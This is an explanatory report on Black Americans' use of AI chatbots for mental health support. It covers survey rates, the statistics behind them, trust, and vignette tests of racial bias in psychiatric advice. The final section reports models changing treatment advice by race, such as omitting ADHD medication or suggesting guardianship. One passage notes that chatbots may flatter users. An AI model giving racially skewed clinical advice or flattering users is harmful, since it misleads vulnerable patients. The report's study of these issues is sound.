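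Some other results fit poorly with the idea that people use AI because they cannot get care. Income made no clear difference. People who were seeing a mental health professional had about twice the odds of using AI compared with people who never had (odds ratio 2.14), and those outside the labour force had about half the odds of those in it. Among respondents who used AI and had ever seen a professional, 31% of Black respondents said they now went less often, but 19% said more often, compared with 28% and 14% of White respondents.

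Ueda and colleagues suggest that stigma, limited access and cultural mistrust may explain the racial gap in AI use. They did not adjust for insurance or ask whether respondents could afford or find a suitable clinician, so this remains a hypothesis. Their adjustment for past counselling may have widened the gap. People who had received counselling used AI more, and Black Americans are less likely to get treatment. This difference in treatment would otherwise lower Black adults' AI use, but comparing people with the same counselling history removes its effect.

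KFF's May poll found a racial difference in how often people cited access to care as a reason for using social media, rather than AI, for health information. Among people who used social media this way, 23% of Black adults, 29% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't afford one. The question did not separate these two reasons.

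The 23% result shows that Black adults more often connect their search for health information online with poor access to a provider, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a figure about AI. KFF found that people with lower incomes were more likely to use social media for health information, while use of AI varied much less with income. KFF could find out whether the racial difference holds for chatbots by publishing the reasons given in its March poll by race, though the poll would include few Black AI users.

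NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found slightly higher trust in AI for health information among people without regular access to care. This is further evidence for the access explanation, but because the difference is slight, access may play some part but probably not the main one.

### Why other surveys report much higher rates

George Mason University's figure of 53.6% is more than three times KFF's 16%, though the two surveys were less than three months apart. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 surveys from several countries. Their estimates varied so widely that the paper could offer only a rough average, about 27% of AI users. One of the 19, a Bipartisan Policy Center survey of 1,000 adults, found 15%. It began two days after George Mason's ended, so a change in behaviour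 cannot explain the difference between those two results.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults, random sample | Using chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, December 2025 | 1,000 US adults, online | Help with mental health or well-being | 15% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults, random sample | Information or advice about mental health in the past year | 16% |
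| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 adults in Israel who already used AI | Emotional support or coping advice, at least once | 29% |
| Ueda and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, commercial panel | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| George Mason University, December 2025 | 507 US adults, online marketplace | Help managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |

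Recruitment probably explains much of the George Mason result. The university found its respondents through a marketplace of online suppliers, which used emails and mobile apps, and surveyed them in a chat-style interface. People willing to take a survey that way may be unusually comfortable with chatbots.

Bodner and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 19 surveys. The five that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, compared with 36% for the other 14. Verification can't fully explain the difference, because the five ranged from 5% of students at one university to 47% in a small sample of community members. Without that community sample, the other four would average 12%.

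The rate of use for mental health support will also be much higher among AI users than among all adults. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval, included only people who already used AI. It found that 29.3% of them, and 47% of those in severe distress, had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice. Gawel (2026) rounded 29.3% up in the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The respondents were Israeli, according to Blizovsky's Hebrew article *In an Israeli survey, 47% of AI users in severe distress turned to it* (2026), so the result is not an estimate for the United States. But if half of all adults used AI, roughly the share of Americans who used chatbots in Pew's survey, 29.3% of users would be about 15% of adults, almost the same as KFF's figure.

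It is easy to confuse a percentage of AI users with a percentage of everyone surveyed. Bodner and colleagues report that in a survey of 499 Americans with mental health conditions, 49% of those who used language models did so for mental health support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives the same result as 49% of participants. The review's own average, 27% of AI users, has a related flaw because it includes surveys, such as KFF's, that counted people who don't use AI.

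Wording also matters, and George Mason's question was broader than KFF's. Ueda and colleagues asked on how many days in a typical week respondents used AI to discuss or deal with their mental health concerns, with zero as an option. That phrasing makes use seem normal and may have encouraged some people to report it. Their respondents were also all under 50. Restricting KFF's results to that age range would raise its figure from 16% to about 22%. That still leaves a 13-point gap to attribute to wording and recruitment, even though KFF asked about a whole year rather than a typical week.

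Figures from outside the United States are even higher. Euronews (2026) reported that more than six in ten people seek mental health advice through AI, citing a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by Ipsos and the insurer AXA. The survey's fieldwork ended just over a week before KFF's began.

These choices affect the racial comparison less than the overall rate, because Black and White respondents in each survey answered the same question. KFF's 21% and 12% give an odds ratio of 1.9, and Pew's 15% and 7% give 2.3. Ueda and colleagues' ratio of 2.09 falls between them, although the overall rate in their survey was more than twice KFF's.

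## Surveys of teenagers and young adults

In KFF's poll, adults under 30 used AI for their mental health far more than older adults did. Surveys of teenagers and people in their early twenties also find high rates, but they differ on whether those rates vary by race. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 21% of Black teenagers and 8% of White teenagers had gotten emotional support or advice from a chatbot. A few weeks after Pew's survey, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found no clear difference between Black and White young people in whether they had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

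According to the same paper, Black youth were "over 5 times more likely" than White youth to ask for such advice at least monthly. That figure is an odds ratio and covers only young people who already used chatbots this way, just 16 of whom were Black.

### RAND's two surveys

McBain and his co-authors, many of them his colleagues at RAND, surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice in 2025. The first survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), asked whether respondents had sought "advice or help" from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The second, in November, added "stressed" to the list. Both surveys used panels that recruit households at random.

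| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Black respondents | 103 | 94 |
| Had ever used AI for mental health advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Did so at least monthly, as a share of users | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Did so at least monthly, as a share of everyone (calculated) | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Found the advice somewhat or very helpful, as a share of users | 92.7% | 91.7% |

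RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) described the change from 13.1% to 19.2% as a rise of more than 40% in a year, although the surveys were only about nine months apart. Powell's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026), a Harvard Gazette interview with co-author Hao Yu, gave the rise as 60%, the figure obtained by rounding the two results to one in eight and one in five.

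Some of the increase may come from the new wording, and a little comes from the second sample being older. Children aged 12 to 14, who use chatbots this way least, made up 30% of the weighted sample in the first survey and 20% in the second. With the first survey's age mix, the November figure would be about 18%.

Most of the increase is probably real, but it came from people who had sought advice only once or did so rarely. The share of all young people who sought advice at least monthly was about 8% both times. People who stop are still counted when a survey asks whether they have *ever* sought advice.

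The high helpfulness ratings also need careful interpretation. In November, 25.0% of users called the advice very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful, and the only other option was "not helpful". A user with no strong opinion would probably choose "somewhat helpful". *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of students in England that included a neutral option. Of those who had used AI for support, 55.9% called it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. McBain and his co-authors add that users may rate chatbots highly because chatbots flatter them.

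Nearly two-thirds of the users in November (63.3%) had told nobody about their use, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Black and White users did not differ clearly, but with only 16 Black users, the survey could have detected only a very large difference. The true rate of use could be higher than 19.2%, because RAND reached under-18s through adults in their household, and teenagers who have kept their use from a parent may not want to report it in a survey the parent agreed to.

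### What "over five times more likely" means

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so it is not a ratio of percentages.

If 35% of White users asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly, their odds of doing so would be 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54. Odds five times as high for Black users would be 2.69. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a share, and 2.69 ÷ 3.69 is 0.73. So 73% of Black users would ask at least monthly, about twice the share of White users. The share could not be five times as high, because that would be 175%.

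How badly an odds ratio misleads depends on how common the behaviour is.

| Share in the comparison group | Share in the other group if the odds ratio is 5 | How many times the share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 35% | 73% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

McBain and colleagues did not publish the percentage for White users. But 35% is a reasonable guess, since the figure for all users was 42.8% and every other racial group had higher odds than White users.

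The odds ratio was 5.45 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 20.66), after adjustment for age, sex, region, living in a metropolitan area and having recently talked to a physician about mental health. On a 35% baseline, that corresponds to about 75% of Black users, with an interval of 44% to 92%. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 57 percentage points. In a group of 16, the difference between 35% and 75% is about six people.

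There is also a fair chance that the result is a fluke. The paper made 32 comparisons among users, covering how often they asked, whether the advice helped and whether they told anyone. Only this one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two such results on average. Its P value of 0.01 was well below the usual threshold of 0.05, but if the comparisons were independent, chance would still produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

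Before weighting, 16 of 94 Black respondents (17%) and 113 of 641 White respondents (18%) had ever used a chatbot for mental health advice. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.55. Combined with the estimates for monthly use, these shares suggest that about 13% of all Black youth and 6% of all White youth ask a chatbot for such advice monthly. That difference would be important, but it is uncertain because the estimate for Black youth is based on 16 users.

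McBain's team noted the small sample and called for follow-up research. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) gave the confidence interval and stated that the result covered only users, but still described Black youth as "more than 5 times as likely" to ask for advice monthly. BlackDoctor.pro's *Black Youth Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* left out both the number and the restriction to users, so readers would think the finding applied to Black youth in general. It may well apply to them, but McBain's study didn't test that.

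The paper suggests this may be because Black youth have less access to professionals or find them less responsive to their needs. RAND did not ask why people used chatbots or whether they had insurance, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Did Black users find the advice less helpful?

In RAND's first survey, Black users had much lower odds than White users of calling the advice helpful (odds ratio 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.65). McBain and colleagues took this as a sign of possible "cultural competency gaps", and the result would support the worry that chatbots serve Black users badly.

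An odds ratio of 0.15 can still mean that most Black users found the advice helpful. If 95% of White users did, for example, about 74% of Black users would have too. The number of Black users was again tiny, probably about a dozen, since there were 103 Black respondents and 13.1% of young people used AI this way.

The second survey suggests the opposite. All the Black users gave the same answer about whether the advice helped, so the researchers could not calculate an odds ratio for helpfulness. They almost certainly said it helped, because Black users made up roughly 12% of users after weighting, and only 8.3% of all users called the advice unhelpful. If the true share of satisfied Black users were 74%, the chance that all 16 in a sample of 16 would be satisfied is less than 1%. The earlier result is therefore poor evidence that young Black people are less satisfied with chatbots, though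 satisfaction doesn't show that the advice was good.

### The larger gap in Pew's survey

Pew Research Center is a better source on race because it designed its sample to compare racial groups. It surveyed 1,458 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, and deliberately included extra Black and Hispanic families. It paid Black panel members $40 for taking part and others $10.

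In that survey, 21% of Black teenagers and 8% of White teenagers reported using AI for emotional support or advice, an odds ratio of about 3.1. That is larger than the ratios of about 2 in the adult surveys and well outside RAND's interval for young people. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the surveys.

The two surveys differ mainly on White youth. Pew's 21% for Black teenagers is fairly close to RAND's 17%, but its 8% for White teenagers is less than half of RAND's 18%. One reason may be that RAND included people aged 18 to 21, who use chatbots this way more, but the wording of the questions may matter too. RAND asked about seeking advice while angry, which would include a boy who asks ChatGPT what to text a friend he is angry with. He may not think of that as "emotional support or advice", the phrase Pew used. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because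 KFF asked adults a broad question about information and advice and still found a racial gap.

Black teenagers also use chatbots more for other things.

| Had used a chatbot | Black teenagers | Hispanic teenagers | White teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| For emotional support or advice | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| For casual conversation | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| To get news | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| To get help with schoolwork | 60% | 62% | 49% |
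| For fun or entertainment | 51% | 49% | 44% |

Pew found that Black and White adults were about equally likely to use chatbots at all. Black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely to use them than White teenagers, which must account for part of the gap in emotional support. It can't account for most of the gap, because Black teenagers were 1.2 times as likely as White teenagers to use chatbots for schoolwork and 2.6 times as likely to use them for emotional support. Among Black teenagers, 37% described themselves as extremely or very confident with the technology, compared with 23% of White teenagers.

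Hispanic adults are more often uninsured than Black adults, yet Hispanic teenagers used chatbots for emotional support much less than Black teenagers did. This counts against the idea that poor access to care drives use, but only weakly, because children's coverage can differ from their parents'.

Parents' attitudes fit the access explanation better. Only 18% of all parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot. The share was 30% among parents with household incomes below $30,000, although they were less comfortable than richer parents with their teenager using chatbots to look things up or for fun. Perhaps parents who would struggle to pay for a therapist are more willing to accept a substitute. Black parents were also more comfortable than White parents with chatbots for emotional support (27% compared with 17%), so Black teenagers may have somewhat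 less reason to hide this use from their parents.

The racial difference may extend to other sensitive health topics. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) found that one in three Americans aged 18 to 29 had used generative AI in connection with substance use, mainly to look up information about substances. This use was more common among Black respondents and among men.

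### Whether young users also see professionals

In RAND's November survey, 27.7% of young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had used a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. The adjusted odds ratio for chatbot use between those who had and had not talked to a physician was 1.89 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). If young people used chatbots mainly because they could not get care, those already in touch with a professional should use them less, not more. However, people in distress are more likely to do both, so the result doesn't rule out that some use a chatbot because a physician's help falls short.

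In Powell's interview, Yu said AI has particular advantages for people in rural areas with few mental health professionals. His survey found no clear difference between metropolitan and other areas (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 2.08), though only 22 users lived outside metropolitan areas.

Of the 662 English students who had used AI for mental health support, 92.1% had also turned to another source, such as family, school or a website, and 46.1% had used formal services. Still, 63.2% wanted more support than they had. Okechukwu and colleagues found higher AI use among students from every minority ethnic background. The National Health Service treats patients in England without charge, so the price of therapy is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference there, although waiting lists and mistrust could be.

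Only 2.7% of the 24,132 students had used AI for support in the past year, much lower than the rate RAND found. The survey ran from February to May 2025 in schools that had chosen to take part, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. It also listed AI among many sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist services. A student who had once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves might not think to report it when AI appears in such a list. RAND instead asked first whether people used chatbots and then what they used them for.

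### Online racism and digital mental health tools

Word In Black wrote that many Black Americans use chatbots to cope with discrimination. In the closest study of that link among young adults, *Online Racism, Digital Mental Health Tools, and Online Mental Health Communication* (2026), Holland, Walker and colleagues surveyed 1,005 Black adults aged 18 to 29 between July and September 2024. Those who encountered more racism online were more likely to have used digital tools for their mental health.

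Participants rated how often they had experienced six things online in the past six months, such as receiving posts with racist comments or seeing videos that portrayed their racial group negatively. The scale ran from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and 89% reported at least some exposure. About half had used one or more digital tools in the past year to get help with their mental health or emotions.

People with more frequent exposure had higher odds of using a tool. The odds ratio for an increase of roughly one point on the five-point scale was 1.72 in a model that adjusted for depression (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.08) and 1.84 in one that adjusted for anxiety (1.53 to 2.21). If half of one group used a tool, about 63% to 65% of a group scoring one point higher would do so. The association was similar for people with and without significant symptoms of depression or anxiety.

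The questionnaire listed wellness apps and websites, apps for treating particular conditions, online or telephone therapy, and online support groups. It did not list AI chatbots, though participants could write in other tools. Someone who saw a human therapist by video counted as a user, so the finding may partly reflect people seeking professional care.

The data also show only an association. Racism may lead people to look for support, but people who join online groups about mental health may also see more racist posts there. Participants reported racism over the past six months and tool use over the past year, so some may have used a tool before the racism they reported. Holland and colleagues adjusted for how often people went online, but not for where they spent that time.

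Participants came from a commercial opt-in panel, with quotas for gender, education and region. Nearly half (49.5%) scored above the cut-off for depression, so they may have been more distressed than young Black adults in general. This would distort the overall rate of tool use more than the link with racism.

Holland and colleagues suggest a daily diary study in which people would record the racism they experienced online and the support they sought that day. If the diary included chatbots, researchers could see whether people open one after a racist encounter, and whether they turn to it before a friend, a support group or a therapist.

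## What Black adults say about trusting AI with their health

Black adults who discuss AI in health care at length describe it as both a possible protection against biased doctors and a new source of bias. In national polls, though, Black adults are less likely than White adults to think AI chatbots do more harm than good.

The most detailed study of these views is *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026), which describes workshops the three researchers held with Black adults in a southeastern US city in June and July 2024. All three work at Google Research, part of the company that makes the Gemini chatbot. Two identify as Black and one as White.

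### Workshops with 18 Black adults

The researchers recruited from a pool of people who had agreed to hear about Google's studies. Of the 147 who responded, 47 qualified, and the researchers chose 18 to get a mix of ages, genders, sexual orientations and familiarity with AI. Participants had to be interested in racial equity in health and either have heard of AI or have some background in health care.

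All 18 participants filled in a questionnaire, and 16 came to workshops of four to six people that lasted up to three hours. In the first round, participants watched videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that detects pain from a patient's face, and discussed how AI can become biased. In the second, they went through their own group's questionnaire results and put stickers on the results that encouraged, worried, surprised or confused them.

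Eleven of the 18 expected AI in medicine to improve patients' outcomes, and 14 expected it to reduce racial bias and unfair treatment. But only seven would want to use a chatbot for mental health, and eight would not, whereas 15 would want AI to screen them for skin cancer.

People who sign up for Google's research are probably friendlier to technology than most people (all but one of the participants had used AI), and some may have held back criticism of a product Google sells. Their objections are therefore stronger evidence than their enthusiasm.

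### What participants feared

Several participants feared that AI would inherit racism from the people who build it. One man thought programmers share the belief that Black people's pain is a myth. A woman said, "We don't need the machine to feel the same way about us."

A model can also become biased through its data, even if its programmers aren't prejudiced. Parker and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and others on software that used past health spending to identify patients who needed extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the software missed more than half of the Black patients it should have flagged. More open-minded programmers would not have fixed this unless they noticed that spending was a poor measure of need. The software was not a language model, so its failure doesn't show whether chatbots treat psychiatric patients differently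 by race.

Some participants also worried about the clinicians who use AI. One woman said that even if software correctly identified her pain, "I still have to rely on the medical staff to do their part." Parker and colleagues conclude that some participants distrust health AI because they would have to trust health providers to use it fairly. A better model would not solve that problem, but it mostly applies to AI in hospitals and clinics. No clinician has to approve or act on what ChatGPT tells a user at home, so a person with this fear might prefer a chatbot to a tool her doctor controls.

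The main privacy concern was being watched. One participant expected people her age to distrust a mental health app because "maybe my therapist is reading this", or because they might get "locked up". Eight of the 18 expected AI to make patients' records less secure.

Guillemet and Korpan (2025), in *Beyond the blank slate*, found similar suspicion in a preliminary survey of 58 Black women, whom they recruited through community and personal networks. Of these women, 67% believed that AI is a tool for spying on people, and 45% thought its creators do not care about their community's well-being. Yet 81% saw many beneficial uses for AI, which means at least 48% held this view and also believed AI is a tool for spying.

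Some of Parker's participants worried that a chatbot would misunderstand them. One man thought that software reading only typed words would miss the inflections in a person's voice, and another participant feared it would fail to recognise distress. Such mistakes could happen to anyone, and would amount to racial bias only if the chatbot misread Black users more often than others.

Participants also worried about dependence. The man who spoke about programmers thought a chatbot could give people a "safe space" between therapy sessions, but also that it could become a crutch, with users typing whatever would make it reassure them. Parker and colleagues use the term "harmful reliance" for a situation that meets four conditions:

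- disadvantaged groups use a tool more than better-off groups do
- the tool harms their well-being
- it works less well than ordinary care
- better-off groups have easier access to ordinary care, use it more or benefit more from it

The first and last conditions probably hold for Black adults and mental health chatbots. The other two depend on how well the chatbots work, so high use is not in itself a success or a danger.

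### AI as a check on doctors

Some participants hoped AI would protect them, and Parker and colleagues compare this protection to armour. One man wanted "something to check the doc". Another thought he had "better chances" with AI than with a White doctor, because a system would not naturally discriminate against him. He said this after the workshop had covered how poor data can bias AI.

The man's comparison could be right even if AI is biased, as long as the doctor he would otherwise see is more biased. Parker and colleagues acknowledge, though, that participants might have been less hopeful had they known more about how models work. The man was also in therapy and taking medication, and said that something on his phone would not be enough help when he was in serious need.

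### What people outside treatment want

Parker and colleagues did not select participants based on their mental health, but *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults* (Popowski et al., 2025) studied 25 Black adults who had experienced depression or anxiety and were not in treatment. In June and July 2023, they joined a 24-day online discussion under pseudonyms. During the last 18 days, they also received messages from Small Steps SMS, an automated text-message programme that teaches coping techniques. It sends prepared exercises and edited stories from people with similar problems. Users can reply, but the programme is not an AI chatbot.

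Eighteen of the 25 participants were wary of discussing their mental health or how racism affected it. Their main fear about talking to people who were not Black, including therapists, was that the listener would play down or dismiss what had happened to them. One woman worried about seeming like the "angry black woman". Stigma was more often the problem with family and friends. One participant's relatives thought that talking about depression meant she belonged in a mental facility. People in Parker's workshops had a similar fear of being "locked up".

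Nearly all participants (23) found text messages a convenient way to learn coping techniques, and one compared the programme to a personal counsellor with "no judgment at all". Fifteen wanted the programme to deal directly with problems that Black people face, such as racism, and participants wanted Black people to write this material. Ten said the stories were a favourite feature. Nine wanted to talk to other Black users, and some wanted links to professional treatment.

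A general-purpose chatbot offers some of this, such as privacy from relatives, but it is not a peer. Participants liked the stories because real people had been through something similar, and a chatbot can only retell such stories or make them up.

Most of the 25 participants had responded to social media advertisements for research on Black mental health, and 20 were women, so the counts are weak evidence about Black adults in general. Participants' enjoyment of the messages over 18 days also doesn't show that the messages relieved anyone's depression.

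### Are Black adults more worried than others?

Parker and Popowski included only Black participants, so their study cannot show whether Black adults worry more than other people. Pew's June 2026 survey allows that comparison. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports answers from 3,488 adults, including 349 Black adults. Pew asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with three problems.

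| Hurt / help / not sure (%) | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian (English speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 30 / 21 / 34 | 43 / 16 / 28 | 35 / 23 / 26 | 25 / 37 / 22 |
| Depression | 25 / 16 / 40 | 39 / 14 / 34 | 31 / 22 / 32 | 26 / 30 / 27 |
| Stress | 21 / 23 / 36 | 31 / 19 / 33 | 28 / 26 / 28 | 21 / 34 / 25 |

Black adults were 10 to 14 percentage points less likely than White adults to say that chatbots do more to hurt than to help. The margin of error for these differences is about 6 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Age doesn't explain them either. Black adults are younger on average, and adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to say that chatbots do more to hurt, so age should have made Black adults more critical.

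On depression, Black adults were 14 points less likely than White adults to answer "hurt" but only 2 points more likely to answer "help", so they were not clearly more positive. The rest of the difference came from people who were unsure, thought chatbots neither help nor hurt, or didn't answer.

The Pew Research Center survey from February shows the same pattern for AI in general. Among Black adults, 26% expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of White adults. About a fifth of each group expected a positive effect, while 27% of Black adults and 18% of White adults were unsure.

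*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that Black participants reported more trust in AI and more willingness to adopt it than White participants did. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a similar result from its own researchers, who suggest that it may reflect "a pragmatic or hopeful openness" and does not mean that AI works well for Black communities.

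These findings count against the idea that Black Americans are unusually afraid of AI. They don't contradict Gore's narrower claim that Black Americans fear racial bias in it, because Pew asked about chatbot users in general. A Black respondent could think that chatbots help most people with stress and still expect worse advice for herself. Concern about racial bias in medicine can also make AI more attractive. Fifteen of Parker's 18 participants called such bias a major problem, and most of the 18 expected AI to reduce it.

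### Why people use a chatbot they distrust

In KFF's March poll, 38% of the people who had used AI for mental health did not trust it even a fair amount to give reliable mental health information. Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 26% of the people who use chatbots for health would be uncomfortable sharing personal health information with one. Worry about AI seems to put some people off using chatbots for health. Among adults more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, 21% used them for this purpose, compared with 60% of those who were more excited.

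One explanation is that people use AI they distrust when their other options seem worse or aren't available. Suppose a woman rates her trust in ChatGPT at 4 out of 10, in the only therapist her insurance covers at 3, and in coping alone at 2. She will use ChatGPT but tell a pollster that she distrusts it. Her neighbour also rates ChatGPT at 4 but rates his therapist at 8, and he uses ChatGPT during a three-month wait for an appointment. A survey about trust in AI alone would record the same answer from both, even though she distrusts the therapist available to her and he is only waiting to see his.

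Some evidence suggests that practical benefits can outweigh distrust. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 users of language models in seven countries, including the United States. Among people with more education or income, those who trusted the models more also used them more for emotional support. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, trust made no clear difference, and use depended on benefits such as round-the-clock availability. Users who perceived bias trusted the models less. If poorer Black Americans behave like the poorer users in this study, many could notice bias, lose trust and still keep using chatbots. However, the study did not compare racial groups, and it included only users, so it missed people who avoid the models because they distrust them.

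The evidence that people turn to AI because they distrust doctors is weaker. In *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery*, people with less trust in the health system were somewhat more likely to use AI for health, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20). In the same survey, 92.3% trusted a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, while 14.6% trusted ChatGPT's. Parker and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and Rich in which Black participants who mistrusted doctors and nurses thought health AI would be just as untrustworthy and unfair.

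People may also trust a chatbot for some purposes but not others. One of Parker's participants had used an AI-supported mental health app and was happy to get writing help from a chatbot, but when asked about relying on one for emotional support, she replied, "Absolutely not!"

Or the people who use chatbots for support and the people who distrust them may largely be different. If 20% of a group use them and 60% distrust them, it is possible that nobody does both. KFF's 38% shows some overlap among adults in general, but KFF did not publish that figure for Black users.

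### Data that could separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions about who uses chatbots most and what would make them stop.

| Explanation | Who should use chatbots most | What should reduce their use |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is better than no care | People who cannot find or afford a clinician | An affordable appointment |
| A chatbot is better than a distrusted clinician | People who can get care but expect unfair treatment | A clinician they trust |
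| People distrust chatbots only with serious problems | People with everyday stress, whatever their access to care | Little effect from better access |
| Users and distrustful people are different people | People who trust chatbots | A loss of trust |

Ueda and colleagues found that people who were seeing a professional used AI more, which doesn't fit the first explanation well. Poor access to care can even discourage AI use. One of Parker's participants thought that people should use AI mental health tools alongside therapy, so she saw a lack of health insurance as a barrier to using them.

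A better test would measure trust in chatbots, trust in clinicians, access to care and chatbot use in the same people. It could build on *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust*, in which Pederson, Azman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,042 Black adults using established questionnaires on medical mistrust, depression and willingness to seek help. Adding questions about chatbots, insurance and waiting times would show whether mistrustful people who can get care use chatbots more than trusting people with the same access.

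One survey would still leave cause and effect unclear. Researchers could instead give free therapy appointments to a randomly chosen half of a group of chatbot users, and let some of them choose a Black therapist. If the appointments reduced chatbot use regardless of the therapist, lack of access to therapy would be the more likely reason people used chatbots. If only appointments with a chosen Black therapist reduced it, trust would be the more likely reason.

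A cheaper study would ask people to choose between options such as a chatbot tonight, an unfamiliar therapist next week and a Black therapist in two months, varying the prices and waits. Word In Black asked its respondents about both trust and use, so it could already report how many of those who distrust AI still use chatbots.

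## Testing whether AI models treat psychiatric patients differently by race

In a vignette test, researchers check a model for racial bias by giving it the same case description several times and changing only the patient's race. Several of these tests in psychiatry have found that race changes the diagnosis or treatment a model suggests. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, and tests of newer models on pain treatment and radiology have found little or no difference by race.

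### An experiment with ten psychiatric cases

Gore's article probably draws on a vignette test by Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave four models ten cases covering five diagnoses, including depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3 that runs on a user's own computers.

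Each model received three versions of each case. According to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*, the neutral version did not mention race, while the implicit version gave the patient a name that population studies link with Black Americans. The explicit version used the same name and also stated the patient's race. With ten cases, three versions and four models, the test produced 120 answers, each with a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

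A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist then compared the answers across the three versions and scored them for bias from 0 to 3, with 3 the most biased. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that diagnoses changed little, with most scoring 1.5 or below and schizophrenia scoring highest. Treatment plans changed more, and most of the models scored 2.0 or above for treatment of schizophrenia and anxiety.

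| Model | Overall bias | Example of a change when the case stated that the patient was Black |
|---|---|---|
| NewMes-15 | Highest | Left out medication for ADHD |
| ChatGPT | In between | Left out medication for ADHD |
| Claude | In between | Suggested guardianship for depression |
| Gemini | Lowest | Put more emphasis on reducing alcohol use in anxiety |

The most striking change is that Claude "suggested guardianship for depression cases" only in the explicit version, according to TechTarget. Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the power to make decisions for the patient, which is a drastic response to depression. The ADHD change would matter to more people, because medication is a standard treatment and a patient who never hears about it may not ask for it.

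### Chance, scoring and the missing White patient

With only 120 answers in total, each model can have answered each version of a case only once. That is a problem because language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical AI agent made different decisions in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts.

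If a model leaves medication out of 20% of its answers, whatever the patient's race, it has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of recommending medication in the neutral version and leaving it out of the explicit one. Ten cases and four models give 40 such pairs, so about six would look like bias against Black patients. About six more would show the opposite change, so researchers need to repeat each prompt and count changes in both directions.

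The experiment also had no White patients. It compared Black patients with patients whose race was not stated. A model might also change its treatment plan for a White patient, or for any patient with a name.

The raters probably knew which answers concerned Black patients, since their task was to compare the versions. This may have led them to see bias in differences they would otherwise have ignored. They could have avoided this by removing every mention of race from the answers, shuffling them and scoring only how good each plan was.

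Even a flawless version of this test would show how a model helps a clinician, not how it talks to someone in distress. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) notes that much of the research on psychiatric bias relies on cases written from a clinician's point of view. People who turn to ChatGPT describe their problems in their own words and may never mention their race, although their dialect might suggest it. Some of the bias could still carry over to these conversations. For example, a model that leaves ADHD medication out of a treatment plan might also fail to tell a user that such medication exists.

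The experiment gives good reason to suspect bias in treatment advice, but it can't show how common that bias is because it used so few cases and didn't repeat any prompts. Companies have since replaced the models it tested.

### Larger tests in psychiatry

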